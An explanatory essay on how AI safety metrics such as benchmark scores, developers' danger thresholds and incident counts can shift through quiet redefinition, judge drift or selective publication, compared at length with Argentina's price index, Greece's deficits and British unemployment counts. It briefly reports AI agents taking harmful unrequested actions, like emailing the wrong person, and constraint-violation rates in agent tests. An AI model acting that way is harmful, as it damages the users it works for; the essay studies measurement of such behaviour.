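# Guarding AI safety metrics against quiet redefinition

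## What a safety metric consists of and how it can change

An AI safety metric is a published number meant to show how dangerous AI systems are or how much harm they have done. Repeated measurements of one quantity, published so that readers can compare them over time, form a series. A series can improve because AI became safer or because someone changed what the number counts. Government statistics on prices and deficits have long had the same problem. Argentina's official price figures and Greece's official deficit figures were false, but most changes to a metric are more mundane than falsification.

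The most familiar AI safety metric is the benchmark score. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a combination of test data and performance measures that a research community shares to compare models. WorkBench, a simple example, gives an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) 690 tasks in a mock office with an inbox, a calendar and a customer database, then checks what has changed. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) reports that GPT-4, the best agent of early 2024, took a harmful action nobody had asked for, such as emailing the wrong person, on 26% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 did so on 1.9% in June 2026. Scores like these already inform decisions about which models to release, according to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026). The EU's AI Act also relies on benchmarks, including for deciding which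 general-purpose models carry systemic risk.

A danger threshold is a level of capability at which a developer has said it must add safeguards or take some other action. For AI that speeds up AI research, Google DeepMind once set the threshold at "substantially accelerating" progress and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. Developers set out these thresholds in documents called safety frameworks. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) found twelve developers that had published one. Regulators, auditors and the public consult the frameworks to learn what a developer has promised, and California requires large developers to publish theirs.

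Incident counts are another kind of safety metric. An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, but the exact definition depends on who is counting. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) takes its yearly totals, 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, from the AI Incident Database, where human editors review each submission. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that also sets statistical standards, runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from news in many languages. It found 435 in January 2026 alone. Some counts can lead to regulatory action. The US car-safety regulator, NHTSA, collects crash reports from makers of automated vehicles and, according to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, uses them to decide what to investigate, which can end in a recall.

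### The parts of a published number

Any of these numbers comes apart into the same pieces.

| Part | WorkBench, harmful actions | AI Incident Database, yearly count |
|---|---|---|
| Concept: what the number is about | Unintended damage by an office agent | Harm or near-harm from AI |
| Population: the cases it draws on | 690 tasks, ten from each template | Reported events, mostly prominent ones in English-language media |
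| Instrument: what does the measuring | A sandbox with five databases and 26 tools, plus the harness | Submitted reports and human editors |
| Scoring rule: how one case gets its mark | Compare the final state of the sandbox with the correct one | An editor accepts or rejects the report |
| Aggregation: how cases become one figure | Share of all tasks | Total for the year |
| Threshold: where a line falls | None | A minimum degree of AI involvement |
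| Publisher | Styles and Miller | The database, and Stanford HAI after it |

The harness is the software, prompts, tools and budget used to test a model. Everything in the table except the publisher is part of the metric's definition, and changing any of it can change the metric's value. Some of these changes are tiny. The 2024 edition of WorkBench asked agents to plot a chart "since" some date, and it failed an agent that drew the right chart if the end date in the file name was one day later than the one in the answer key. The 2026 scoring rule accepts either date.

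A metric's figures can also change while its definition stays the same. The incident database keeps adding old incidents, so its total for a past year depends on the day you look. A change to a published figure is called a revision, and the OECD's *Data and Metadata Reporting and Presentation Handbook* (2007) lists eight common reasons for one. Several involve late or better source data, and one is a new definition. A vintage is the series as it stood on a given date, so two people who quote different totals for 2024 may just be using different vintages.

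### One equation for a score

For benchmark scores, Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, puts the whole dependence into one line. Without the indices that he also attaches to the score and the error term, it reads:

$$Y = h_{b,v}(\theta_{m,t};\, p, r, j) + \varepsilon$$

- $Y$ is the observed score.
- $m$ is the model.
- $b$ is the benchmark family, for instance WorkBench, and $v$ is its version.
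- $p$ is the protocol: the prompts and the agent software around the model.
- $r$ is the resource budget, meaning how much computing the model may spend on its answers.
- $j$ is the judge, the person, program or second model that marks them.
- $t$ is the date of the observation.
- $\theta$ (theta) is the property one actually wants to know, which nobody observes directly and which may have several dimensions.
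- $h$ is the function that turns that property into a score. It differs between benchmarks and between versions.
- $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is error.

Costa calls this equation an accounting identity, a way to make the assumptions behind a trend explicit, and does not estimate it. Theta has a date because a model can change while its name stays the same. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* mentions providers that reroute requests, compress the model or change how they serve it without telling users.

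The identity pays off once you subtract one score from another. Take an older model with property $\theta$ on version $v$ and a newer one with property $\theta'$ on version $v'$, and hold the rest still:

$$Y' - Y = [h_{v'}(\theta') - h_{v'}(\theta)] + [h_{v'}(\theta) - h_v(\theta)] + \text{noise}$$

The left bracket measures the change in AI, while the right bracket measures the effect of changing the test with the model held fixed, which does not reflect progress.

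Styles and Miller measured the right bracket for task completion. The same GPT-4 completed 49% of tasks on the old version and 57% on the corrected one, so eight points came from a fairer test. The score published for GPT-4 in 2024 was 43%, also on the old tasks, and Styles and Miller do not break down the six-point difference between 43% and 49%. They did replace the 2024 harness, which had to extract the agent's actions from free text, so a change in $p$ is a plausible cause.

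Styles and Miller give no such same-model comparison for harmful actions, so the fall from 26% to 1.9% reflects both better models and a new test and harness. Most of the fall is probably real, because GPT-4-turbo, a close relative of GPT-4, still did harm on 22.3% of tasks in the 2026 runs, under the same test version and harness as Claude Fable 5. But the tasks and answers have been public since 2024 and newer models may have seen them in training, so Styles and Miller treat the improvement over time as an upper bound.

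Results can look less encouraging when only the model $m$ changes. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios with the same four judges. The misalignment rate fell in five families and rose in four, though several of those changes were within sampling noise.

Keeping everything fixed is not always possible or desirable. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) uses a looser rule, under which two scores are comparable if they address the same target and differ only in ways that the declared conditions permit. The resource budget is an example of why these conditions have to be declared. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which bases a threshold on a general capability index, points out that if extra computing mainly helps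 newer models, a score on a small budget is a lower bound on what they can do. If it also helps older models, the baseline trend may shift, so it has to be reassessed.

### A small example

Suppose a city counts accidents with delivery robots and finds 120 in the first year. It then adds a rule that an accident counts only if it caused at least $1,000 of damage. The same 120 accidents happen in the second year, but 30 of them cause less damage than that, so the city reports 90.

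The published count falls from 120 to 90, or 25%, although the streets are as dangerous as before. The count is 120 in both years under the old rule and 90 in both years under the new one, which leaves out minor accidents. The apparent improvement comes only from comparing a figure under one rule with a figure under the other. Statisticians call the point where the rule changes a series break. The new rule can also hide a deterioration. If accidents rise to 160 and a quarter of them are still minor, the city publishes 120 again, even though accidents have increased by a third.

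NHTSA made a similar change in June 2025. Under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), companies must report a minor crash of an automated vehicle if they expect the property damage to exceed $1,000, and some crashes below that threshold must still be reported. According to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, companies no longer have to report a crash in which another vehicle hits the automated one, the damage is under $1,000, and nobody needs a hospital or a tow truck. The order also ended most duplicate reporting of the same crash by several companies, which lowers the number of reports without changing the number of crashes.

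### Six ways a series can mislead

Falsification means publishing figures that do not follow from the stated definition, even if the definition is sound. For example, a developer that publishes a failure rate of 2% when its own rules give 5% has falsified the rate.

In a quiet redefinition, the new figure does follow from the metric's definition, but that definition has changed, and ordinary readers of the series do not learn of the change or its effect. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research is an example. A later version of its framework dropped both the "2x", the threshold's only multiplier, and the 2020–2024 baseline, and referred only to acceleration "from historical rates". The announcement nevertheless described the capability levels as "sharpened", Zhu notes.

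In selective publication, the publisher keeps a metric's definition unchanged but chooses which true figures to show. Stanford HAI looked for published results from seven prominent models on nine benchmarks for safety and responsible AI, and most were missing. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two benchmarks. Stanford HAI adds that developers do run internal safety tests, so the gap is at least partly in what they disclose. Outsiders can't tell whether a missing result means that the test wasn't run or that the developer withheld a result it disliked.

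Suspension means that the publisher stops all or part of a series. NHTSA's 2025 order did this for one group of crashes. Makers of cars with driver assistance no longer have to report a crash if the car needs a tow but nobody dies or goes to hospital, no airbag opens, and no pedestrian or cyclist is struck. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* objected to this change. The order announced it openly, but nobody can use this series to learn whether such crashes became more common afterwards.

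A series can also become misleading if its definition stays the same while the thing it measures changes. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) gives the example of hate speech, whose forms, targets and meanings within particular communities shift over time while a fixed test set does not. A model could keep its excellent score on an old list of slurs but miss the ones people use now. The OECD accepts that breaking a series completely may be better than continuing it with concepts that no longer match reality.

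In the last case, the instrument drifts while the written definition stays fixed. AI metrics are especially exposed to this because so many of them use another AI model as the judge, and the provider can replace that model while the rubric stays the same. *Who Drifted* (2026), a paper on telling changes in the judge from changes in the system it judges, created a harsher judge by keeping the model and the 0-to-4 scale and adding an instruction to be strict and pick the lower score when torn. To anyone who saw only the scores, the judged system would seem to have got worse. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which rests on 14,882 judgements, found that a judge's age does not predict whether it will be stricter or milder, and that a new judge can also rank the answers in a different order, which no single correction factor can fix.

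### Announced changes, and how quiet is quiet

An announced and justified change of definition differs from all of these, although it breaks the series just as thoroughly. The OECD wants users to be warned well in advance, then told exactly what changed, why, and, where possible, how large the effect is. Styles and Miller nearly meet this standard. They describe representative corrections with the reason for each, estimate that the fixes affect about 14% of tasks on a broad reading, publish the eight-point effect on GPT-4, and warn against comparing a 2026 score with a 2024 one. NHTSA announced its damage threshold, explained that it reduces the burden on companies, and keeps the data from before June 2025 in a separate archive.

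But a reader who sees NHTSA's crash totals in a news story's chart may never see any of that. A change can be more or less quiet. A publisher can disclose it in the headline, in a footnote, or in a linked document that almost nobody opens, and in each case can truthfully say that the change was public.

Zhu examined 392 material changes to safety frameworks for which the developer had published some account of the revision. The accounts omitted 30% of these changes. For another 34%, they named the general class of commitment that had changed but not how it had changed. Whether 30% or 64% of the changes were silent therefore depends on how much one expects readers to find out for themselves. One update of Anthropic's framework had five material changes. A marked-up copy showed all five, but a reader who relied on only the two written summaries could not have identified two of them.

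These changes don't require bad faith. The city in the example gets its 25% whether it added the damage rule to make the mayor look good or to reduce paperwork for its clerks, and the corrections to WorkBench were plainly improvements. Someone checking whether a trend is real can ignore motive and ask whether both figures use the same definition. Zhu also separates these questions. By his stricter count, which also treats a change as silent if the account named only its general class, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. He still inferred no intent, because the people who write change logs may just be more interested in the new things they have built.

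## How Argentina and Greece published false figures

Falsifying a national statistic takes cooperation. Price collectors, analysts and managers all handle a price index before it is published, and a national deficit combines accounts from ministries, hospitals and town halls. Anyone who wants a false figure has to control these people or the data they send. Argentina's government took control of the staff who produced its price index, and the country's inflation figures were unreliable from 2007 to 2015. Greece's statistics office depended on the finance ministry, which also supplied much of the deficit data, and Greece repeatedly misreported its deficits between 1997 and 2009.

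### The takeover of Argentina's price index

A consumer price index tracks the cost of a basket of goods and services. Collectors record prices in shops, and the statistics office averages the price changes, weighting each item by its share of household spending. Berumen and Beker write in *Argentina. An update on credibility in CPI and other Official Statistics* that Argentina's statistics office, INDEC, had earned a good reputation since 1968. Graciela Bevacqua had run its price-index department for ten years.

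According to Bevacqua, the pressure on her department concerned the decimals in the monthly rate, the handling of particular items and the sample of prices. The decimals matter because monthly rates compound. If prices rise 1.9% every month, they rise 25% in a year. If each monthly figure is cut to 1%, the annual figure comes to less than 13%.

In January 2007 Guillermo Moreno, the secretary of commerce, took charge of the index and brought in new procedures. The government replaced Bevacqua with a political appointee who did as Moreno said. Most accounts date her removal to January, though Berumen and Beker put it at the end of the year. Other experienced staff were soon fired, forced to resign or moved to other posts.

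The new management then stopped collecting the prices of some items and instead accepted figures from the ministries of tourism and health, without explaining how the ministries had arrived at them. In April 2008 INDEC stopped publishing the prices of individual goods, so nobody outside could compare them with the prices in shops. The union at INDEC obtained some of these prices and published them in February 2012. The index had beef at 11.92 pesos a kilogram when shops charged 35, and bread at 3.51 when shops charged 7.

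The union was a party to the dispute. Also, an index measures changes in prices, so a price that was always too low would not by itself reduce measured inflation. But if the index used real prices before the takeover, gaps this large mean that it left out years of price increases.

For 2007, INDEC reported inflation of 8.5%. Displaced staff put it at about 22% or more. In the following years the official rate stayed between 5% and 11%, while estimates from independent economists, surveys of expectations and the statistical offices of Argentina's own provinces were more than double that. The provincial figures are the strongest evidence of these, because they came from official bodies doing the same job.

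The false index also made other official statistics implausible. INDEC reported that prices rose 9.5% and wages 29.4% in 2011, which would mean the average worker could buy about 18% more after one year. Berumen and Beker also point out that INDEC counted 2.6 million poor people when 6 million lived in households receiving a child benefit. That comparison is weaker evidence, since a family can qualify for a benefit without falling below the poverty line.

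Officials defended the new procedures before an academic council that the economy minister had appointed, and the members reportedly left satisfied. But a University of Buenos Aires report concluded that INDEC no longer had the technical competence for the work, even under the procedures it said it followed. The report also noted that almost a third of INDEC's technical and professional staff had at most three years' experience.

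### Who gained and who paid

Lower official inflation gave the government better headlines, in a country with a history of hyperinflation, and reduced the official number of poor people. *In Argentina, inflation data row kindles fears of political meddling* (Miller, 2026) explains that it also reduced the government's payments on bonds whose value rose with the official index. Suppose the state owed 100 pesos on such a bond at the start of 2007. At 8.5% inflation, the debt grows to 108.5 pesos by year's end, and at 22% it grows to 122. The holder loses 13.5 pesos, about 11% of what an accurate index would have given. The Economist, in an article that Berumen and Beker quote, put the total loss to bondholders in the billions of dollars.

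Higher borrowing costs offset some of this saving. The International Statistical Institute's *Update on the Situation with the Argentine CPI* (2012) attributed them to Argentina's low credit rating, and noted that the rating agency Moody's gave the unreliable price data as a reason for not raising the rating.

People who wanted a better figure turned to private estimates, so the government began punishing the estimators. From February 2011 it fined them 500,000 pesos each, about $125,000, under a law from the last months of the military dictatorship, according to letters from the American Statistical Association (2012). Repeat fines and reported threats of prison followed. Bevacqua, by then a private consultant, faced lawsuits that put her home at risk.

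Eleven organisations stopped publishing their estimates. Some kept calculating them and passed them privately to legislators, who gave the press the average without naming the organisations. The Economist dropped INDEC's figures in February 2012 and switched to an index that a company in the United States, beyond the Argentine government's reach, built from online prices.

Almost a hundred women from 20 of the poorest districts around Buenos Aires collected prices themselves every month from a sample of 330 local shops. They found that basic food prices rose 25% over ten months. Their figure for April 2012 was 4.58%, compared with INDEC's 0.8%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the women priced only basic food in poor districts, but such a wide gap is hard to explain by the choice of shops.

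### Five years of deadlines

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) obliges its members to supply accurate data. On 1 February 2012 it regretted that Argentina had made no progress in bringing its index into line with international guidelines, and the IMF's board gave the country 180 days to take specific measures (IMF, 2012). In September the IMF found too little progress (IMF, 2012). On 1 February 2013 it issued a declaration of censure, a formal finding that Argentina had breached its obligations (IMF, 2013).

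The censure came with another deadline, September 2013. If Argentina missed it, the IMF could declare the country ineligible for IMF loans and later suspend its voting rights, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Fund censures Argentina over inflation figures* (2013). Argentina's economy minister, Hernán Lorenzino, answered that the IMF punishes countries that do not follow its prescriptions, but promised a new national consumer price index within the year, according to MercoPress' *Argentina lashes back at the IMF but announces new CPI* (2013).

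In December, after the deadline had passed, the IMF (2013) noted that Argentina had still not adopted the measures. The board responded by setting three more deadlines, the last in February 2015, according to Public Finance Focus' *Argentina’s deadline to improve economic data extended by IMF*. INDEC launched a national index in early 2014, but the same government still controlled the office. The IMF's *Argentina Staff Report for the 2026 Article IV Consultation* (2026) counts all of 2007 to 2015 as a period of unreliable statistics, so the new definition evidently did not fix the problem.

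A new government took office in December 2015. INDEC's new leadership suspended the old index and published a rebuilt one in June 2016, and the IMF lifted the censure that November. Outside pressure may have kept attention on the problem, but Argentina published a credible index only after voters had replaced the government.

### A basket from 2004

Miller reports that INDEC's inflation figures now broadly match independent forecasts. In February 2026, however, INDEC's head, Marco Lavagna, resigned. The economy minister, Luis Caputo, confirmed that the reason was a disagreement about postponing an update to the index.

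The index still takes its weights from a household spending survey of 2004–05. The basket gives importance to newspapers, DVDs and landline phones, and too little to health care and electricity, according to *Argentina's 5 straight months of surging inflation undercount the severity, economists say* (Debre, 2026). INDEC had prepared new weights from a 2017–18 survey, and the new method had been ready for over a year, according to the American Statistical Association's *LinkedIn post on Argentina CPI situation* (2026). INDEC planned to first use the new weights on 10 February, and Lavagna resigned eight days before that date.

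Caputo said that the new inflation index would have to wait until the fall in inflation was fully consolidated, and that it made little difference anyway, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Argentina’s INDEC head steps down amid controversy over new inflation index*. In the Buenos Aires Times' *Government denies interference after INDEC chief’s departure* (2026), he called the INDEC chief's departure friendly and said there was nothing to hide. Opposition politicians called the delay a trick to protect the president, Javier Milei, who had made lower inflation his main achievement.

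Unlike in 2007, INDEC is applying its stated definition, and the January figure it published after the resignation, 2.9% for the month, was higher than most private estimates. But an old definition can bias a series even if nobody falsifies a price. Suppose utility bills rise 6% in a month and everything else rises 2%. The index rises 2.2% if utilities have 5% of the weight and 2.4% if they have 10%.

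I've made those weights up for the illustration, but the results match an estimate for October 2026.

The official rate for October was 2.2%, while the consultancy Equilibra calculated 2.4% using the newer weights (Perfil, *La inflación de octubre fue del 2,2%, pero con la nueva medición*, 2026). Over the first ten months of the year, prices rose 28.1% by Equilibra's calculation and 26.3% by the official one, so the price level was about 1.4% higher under the new weights. The gap between INDEC's figures and those of its displaced staff was about 12% in 2007 alone.

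Santiago Casas, an economist quoted in Perfil, cautions that the old weights do not systematically understate inflation, since the new ones give a lower figure in some months. The direction depends on which prices are rising fastest. Utility bills are currently among them because the government is cutting subsidies. If it waits until inflation is low, the subsidy cuts may also be over, and the new weights would no longer raise the reported figure. Using the metric's own value to choose when to update its definition biases the series. An AI developer would introduce the same bias if it had a harder safety test ready but waited for its models to improve before switching.

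Ámbito's *INDEC* reports that in September 2026 the government's spokesman conceded that the method needed updating but ruled out an update because an election year was near. The method still had not been updated by early December. Salvia, who directs a poverty research centre, says in La Arena's *Agustín Salvia* (2026) that INDEC depends on the economy ministry and will have to do what the minister tells it. The IMF has urged Argentina to publish inflation figures with updated weights soon and to make INDEC more independent.

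### Greece's shrinking deficits

EU governments report their deficits and debts twice a year to Eurostat, the European Commission's statistics office. EU rules limit the deficit to 3% of GDP and specify what counts as revenue and spending. In March 2004 Greece reported deficits below the limit for every year from 2000 to 2003. By September, after questions from Eurostat and an audit the Greek government had launched that spring, Greece had revised all four to above the limit. The figures below, in percent of GDP, come from the European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010).

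| Deficit for | First figure | Revised figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2.0 (March 2004) | 4.1 (September 2004) |
| 2001 | 1.4 (March 2004) | 3.7 (September 2004) |
| 2002 | 1.4 (March 2004) | 3.7 (September 2004) |
| 2003 | 1.7 (March 2004) | 4.6 (September 2004) |
| 2008 | 5.0 (April 2009) | 7.7 (October 2009) |
| 2009, planned | 3.7 (spring 2009) | 12.5 (October 2009) |

The revised figures changed again. By April 2007, the reported deficit for 2003 had reached 6.2% of GDP, more than three times the first figure. It then fell to 5.6% because Greece had raised its estimate of GDP.

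The two figures for 2009 were forecasts for a year still in progress, and Eurostat does not check forecasts. The Commission attributed the jump to the economic crisis, overspending in an election year and accounting decisions, so the jump was not due to misreporting alone. In November 2010 Eurostat put the actual deficit for 2009 at 15.4%. Eurostat had accepted that figure, but critics in Greece called it inflated, and prosecutors pursued Andreas Georgiou, the statistician responsible for it.

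Much of the understatement came from how Greece classified transactions. When a government buys shares at a fair price, it exchanges money for an asset, so the purchase does not add to the deficit. Greece recorded money it put into public companies as share purchases even where EU rules required it to count the money as spending. It also counted some EU grants as revenue when they arrived but not as spending when it passed them on to others. This lowered the reported deficit, which the grants should not have affected.

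Other spending was missing from the accounts. Greece told Eurostat it had full information on military equipment deliveries, but these were confidential and only a small part reached the accounts. Correcting this added 1.9% of GDP to the deficit for 2000 alone. Hospitals had also left €1.3 billion of spending from 2002 to 2004 unrecorded. Greece assured Eurostat in 2005 that this would not happen again. A later survey found about €3.3 billion of unpaid hospital bills for 2005 to 2008, but the statistics office recorded only about €2.3 billion.

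In a few cases, officials had the right number but sent a wrong one. The debt division of the General Accounting Office, part of the finance ministry, had correctly calculated a €495 million item for accrued interest by March 2009. The tables the same office sent to the statisticians in April and early October showed €45 million.

### How much of the 2008 revision was fraud?

Between April and 21 October 2009, Greece raised its reported deficit for 2008 by €6.3 billion. The Commission examined the items behind the increase, and its judgements varied widely from one item to another.

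| Item | Added, € million | Commission's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital bills | 2,600 | Deliberate misreporting earlier, then a wrong decision to add €2.5 billion to 2008 |
| State budget balance | 710 | Major doubts about the correction |
| Taxes | 650 | Probably an error in estimation |
| Social security and local government | 600 | Insufficient explanation for social security |
| Accrued interest | 450 | Deliberate misreporting |
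| Abolished off-budget accounts | 300 | Deliberate misreporting |
| Transfer to DEKA, a privatisation body | 230 | Probably an error |
| Debts taken over through guarantees | 218 | Unwillingness to follow the rules |
| Cancelled swaps | 210 | Deliberate misreporting |
| Other | 344 | Mixed |

A swap is a contract to exchange streams of payments, and a government that cancels one may receive a lump sum. Greece had counted this money as revenue, which EU rules do not allow.

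The Commission called three items deliberate without qualification: interest, abolished accounts and swaps. Together they come to €960 million, or 15% of the revision. Hospital bills would raise that share, but it is unclear by how much. The survey supported adding about €1 billion, spread over several years. The finance ministry instead ordered the statistics office to add €2.5 billion, all to 2008, over the office's objections. The true total was still unknown.

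The order came after an election and a change of government, and a new government has an interest in assigning old bills to its predecessor's term. So political influence probably affected the October correction as well as the figures it replaced. That does not mean 7.7% was too high overall, since Eurostat's figure for 2008 had risen to 9.4% by November 2010.

### An office under the finance ministry

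Greece's figures were open to influence without a purge of the statistics office, because the office lacked independence from the finance ministry, whose accounting office compiled the tables for central government. Officials sometimes exchanged data by phone, without written records, and often nobody was named as responsible for a number. When Eurostat asked whether the state budget balance had included proceeds from privatisation, the statistics office said no, but the accounting office said yes and gave a figure of €745 million for 2007.

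In October 2009, the head of Greece's statistics office told Eurostat about the pressure he had been under. He said that the accounting office had given him figures implying a 2008 deficit of 6.7%, and that he was then told to hold them until after a meeting with the minister. On 21 October, he said, he was told to send new figures whatever his objections. The new figures reached Eurostat the afternoon before its press release.

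From 2004 Eurostat visited Greece ten times and attached five reservations, which are public warnings about data quality, to Greek figures. This caught some errors. In 2008, for example, its questions led to an increase in the reported deficit for 2007 from 2.8% to 3.5%. But Eurostat could check methods much better than the data that went into them. When it asked about hospital debts in April 2009, Greece sent official health ministry documents certifying the amounts, and Eurostat validated the 5.0% figure. The Commission later conceded that, in hindsight, this was a mistake.

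After the 2004 revisions, the Commission had asked for stronger powers, including regular in-depth visits to every country and a general right to information. Member governments agreed only to exceptional visits, limited to statistical matters. Eurostat had no power to audit, and its rules relied on governments reporting in good faith. Those rules also applied only to official producers of statistics, and Greece had never designated its finance ministry as one.

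The remedies had the same limits. The Commission opened legal proceedings against Greece in 2004 and closed them in 2007, once Greece had dealt with the specific faults in the complaint. Eurostat and Greece also agreed on a detailed plan of technical improvements, but the Commission concluded that even full compliance would not have prevented the deliberate misreporting of 2009.

Technical work could depend on political will. In 2008 Eurostat asked Greece to sort out a large group of treasury accounts whose contents even the accounting office could not fully identify. In the meantime, the two sides agreed to count half of the balances towards the deficit. On 10 October 2009 the accounting office wrote that the sorting would take until the end of the year. It finished by 16 October, after the new government told it to hurry and gave it more staff.

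Outsiders could walk into a shop in Argentina and see that the official price of bread was wrong, but they could not look up the Greek government's swaps or unpaid hospital bills. An evaluator that receives an AI developer's incident log is closer to Eurostat's position, because it can check whether the developer counted the listed incidents correctly but not whether the list is complete.

In November 2009 Eurostat met the Greek statistics and accounting offices, and everyone present agreed that the existing arrangements could not guarantee figures free of political interference. The Commission wanted an independent statistics office but did not think independence would be enough, so it also wanted the agency that supplied each raw figure to certify and sign it, and a named senior official to take responsibility for it.

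## How lawful redefinitions changed jobless and crime figures

Reported unemployment can fall without anyone entering a false number if the definition of who counts as unemployed changes. Britain's definition changed repeatedly between 1979 and 1994, mostly as a by-product of changes to benefits. China's changed in January 2024, after five months in which the statistics bureau published no youth unemployment rate. In England and Wales, the written rules for recording a crime stayed the same, but police figures went wrong because officers often didn't follow them.

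### From jobseekers to claimants

Until October 1982, Britain's unemployment count covered people registered at a jobcentre as looking for work. They had to claim benefits at a separate office. In March 1981 a government efficiency review recommended making registration voluntary, because registration was a poor test of whether someone was available for work. That change would leave jobcentre records incomplete, so the government decided to count people claiming benefits instead. The employment secretary, Norman Tebbit, put the savings at 1,350 staff and £10 million a year, according to Hansard (1982), the official record of Parliament.

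The new jobless count was 190,000 lower on average. Hansard (1986) attributes the difference to three changes. Better and more up-to-date records lowered the count by 78,000, and leaving out registered jobseekers who claimed no benefit lowered it by another 135,000. Including severely disabled people, whom the old count had excluded, raised it by 23,000.

Only the 78,000 is a correction of errors. The 135,000 were still unemployed, but the new count left them out because they had no claim. Tebbit nevertheless told Parliament that the new figures were more accurate, and he offered as a check the April 1981 census, which had found 2,496,000 unemployed people. The old count for that month was 2,426,000, about 3% lower than the census, and the new one was 2,279,000, about 9% lower. The old count was probably closer because its errors partly cancelled out. It missed some jobseekers but still counted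 others for a fortnight or more after they had found work.

The opposition called the change a cosmetic device, timed for an approaching election. The timing is weak evidence of that, because the government had accepted the recommendation in July 1981 and explained the new method in its *Employment Gazette* before the switch. Ministers also seem to have misjudged the effect. In early 1982 they expected the count to fall by about 50,000, according to Hansard's *Unemployed persons*. They would presumably have had a better estimate if they had designed the switch to hide unemployment.

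Tebbit published figures on both bases for the previous twelve months, and the government soon extended the new series back to 1971. But when an MP asked for both counts to continue, Tebbit replied that this was impossible because people no longer had to register. The name of the series also stayed the same. In March 1983 the government said it would keep presenting the number of claimants as "the measure of unemployment" (Hansard, 1983).

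### Two changes or thirty-one?

Ministers gave different answers when MPs asked how often the method of counting the unemployed had changed since 1979. A written answer in March 1986 listed five changes with a discernible effect. That November, Kenneth Clarke said there had been three, while an opposition MP put the number nearer 18 and said they had changed the count by almost 500,000 people (Hansard, 1986). By October 1988 the official answer was two (Hansard, 1988). The low answers covered only changes to the counting method and left out changes to the benefit rules that determined who could be counted.

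The Unemployment Unit, a campaigning research group, listed 31 changes to the unemployment count. Government statisticians reviewed each one in the Central Statistical Office's *Labour Market Trends* (1995). They found nine changes large enough to break the series, counting two linked changes in 1983 as one. They accepted ten others as breaks in principle but judged the effects negligible, and dismissed the rest as irrelevant.

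| Date | Change | Estimated effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | Unemployed people sign on every two weeks, not weekly | +20,000 |
| November 1981 | Men of 60 and over on long-term benefit need not sign on | −37,000 |
| October 1982 | Count moves from registered jobseekers to claimants | −190,000 |
| April–August 1983 | More men of 60 and over need not sign on | −162,000 |
| July 1985 | Correction of records in Northern Ireland | −5,000 |
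| March 1986 | Compilation two weeks later, to drop people who had left | −50,000 |
| September 1988 | Most 16- and 17-year-olds lose their entitlement | −90,000 |
| July 1989 | Redundant miners need not sign on | −15,500 |
| February 1994 | Northern Ireland joins the national computer system | −1,500 |

Eight of the nine changes lowered the count, and together the nine removed about 531,000 people from it. This total is rough because each estimate applies to the time of its own change, but it is large compared with the 2.4 million claimants in December 1994 (Hansard, 1995). About a quarter of the reductions corrected overcounting. Most of the others came from people, many of them older men, who no longer had to sign on or could no longer claim.

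Critics arrived at much larger totals. The Unemployment Unit estimated that a 1986 programme of interviews and stricter tests of whether claimants were available for work cut the jobless count by 200,000 to 300,000. Radical Statistics, a group critical of official figures, put the reduction from the stricter test at 95,000 after one year. The government's statisticians said the test had no effect, because the rules for paying benefit had not changed and anyone available for work would still qualify.

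This dispute depends on a distinction the statisticians drew between two effects of a change. The "count effect" covers everyone who leaves the count because of the change, while the "discontinuity effect" covers only those who leave even though their situation in the labour market is the same as before. If a new rule pushes a claimant into a job, unemployment has fallen and the series should fall too. The series has a break only when claimants leave the count but are still looking for work.

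The distinction is sound but hard to apply. Benefit records showed that a person had stopped claiming, but often not what they did next. The statisticians assumed that people who were really looking for work would pass the stricter tests. Critics thought that many of them would be put off or wrongly refused, and benefit records alone could not show which view was right.

The unemployment rate could also fall while the count stayed the same. In 1986 the government introduced a rate that divided the number of unemployed people by a larger workforce, which included the self-employed and the armed forces. For example, 3 million unemployed people would be 12.5% of a workforce of 24 million but 11.1% of a workforce of 27 million. The larger workforce is arguably the better base, and the government kept the old rate available, but a reader who saw only the new rate could mistake the difference for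 an improvement.

### A consistent series on a shrinking definition

After each of the nine changes, the statisticians removed the break from their main series by recalculating the national figures back to 1971 as if the current coverage had always applied. These recalculated figures are called a backcast. For the city with the delivery robots, a backcast would show 90 accidents in both years.

Critics wanted the opposite calculation, current unemployment under the 1979 rules. Tim Holt, the head of the statistics office, refused to supply it, arguing that nobody could know how many people would claim under rules that no longer existed (Hansard, 1996). A backcast needs less guesswork, because the statisticians know roughly how many people in the old count belonged to the excluded group.

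He was right about the difficulty, but a backcast removes older men or teenagers from the whole series, so nobody can use that series to learn whether unemployment among them later rose. Each new backcast also lowers the earlier figures, so the figure published in 1981 does not appear in the 1995 edition.

Peter Moore, a former president of the Royal Statistical Society, wrote in *Official Statistics* (Moore, 1994) that the media had given official statisticians a raw deal. According to an MP's summary in Hansard (1995), the society's own working party nevertheless concluded that year that the public did not trust the unemployment figures. It valued the claimant count for being fast and detailed enough for local figures, but warned that any count based on benefit records would change with benefit rules.

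Britain already had an alternative in its Labour Force Survey, which asked people about their situation and applied the definition of the International Labour Organisation (ILO), a United Nations agency. This definition counts people as unemployed, whether or not they claim benefits, if they have no job, have looked for one in the past four weeks and could start within two, or if they are waiting to start a job they have already found. Britain had used this definition since 1984 but published the results only once a year until 1992.

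The two measures covered quite different people, although ministers pointed out that their trends were broadly similar. *Chart 3*, from the journal Sociological Research Online, uses an index that would be 100 if both measures counted the same people as unemployed and 0 if they had nobody in common. In 1995 the index was 44.6, so fewer than half of the people counted as unemployed on at least one measure were counted on both.

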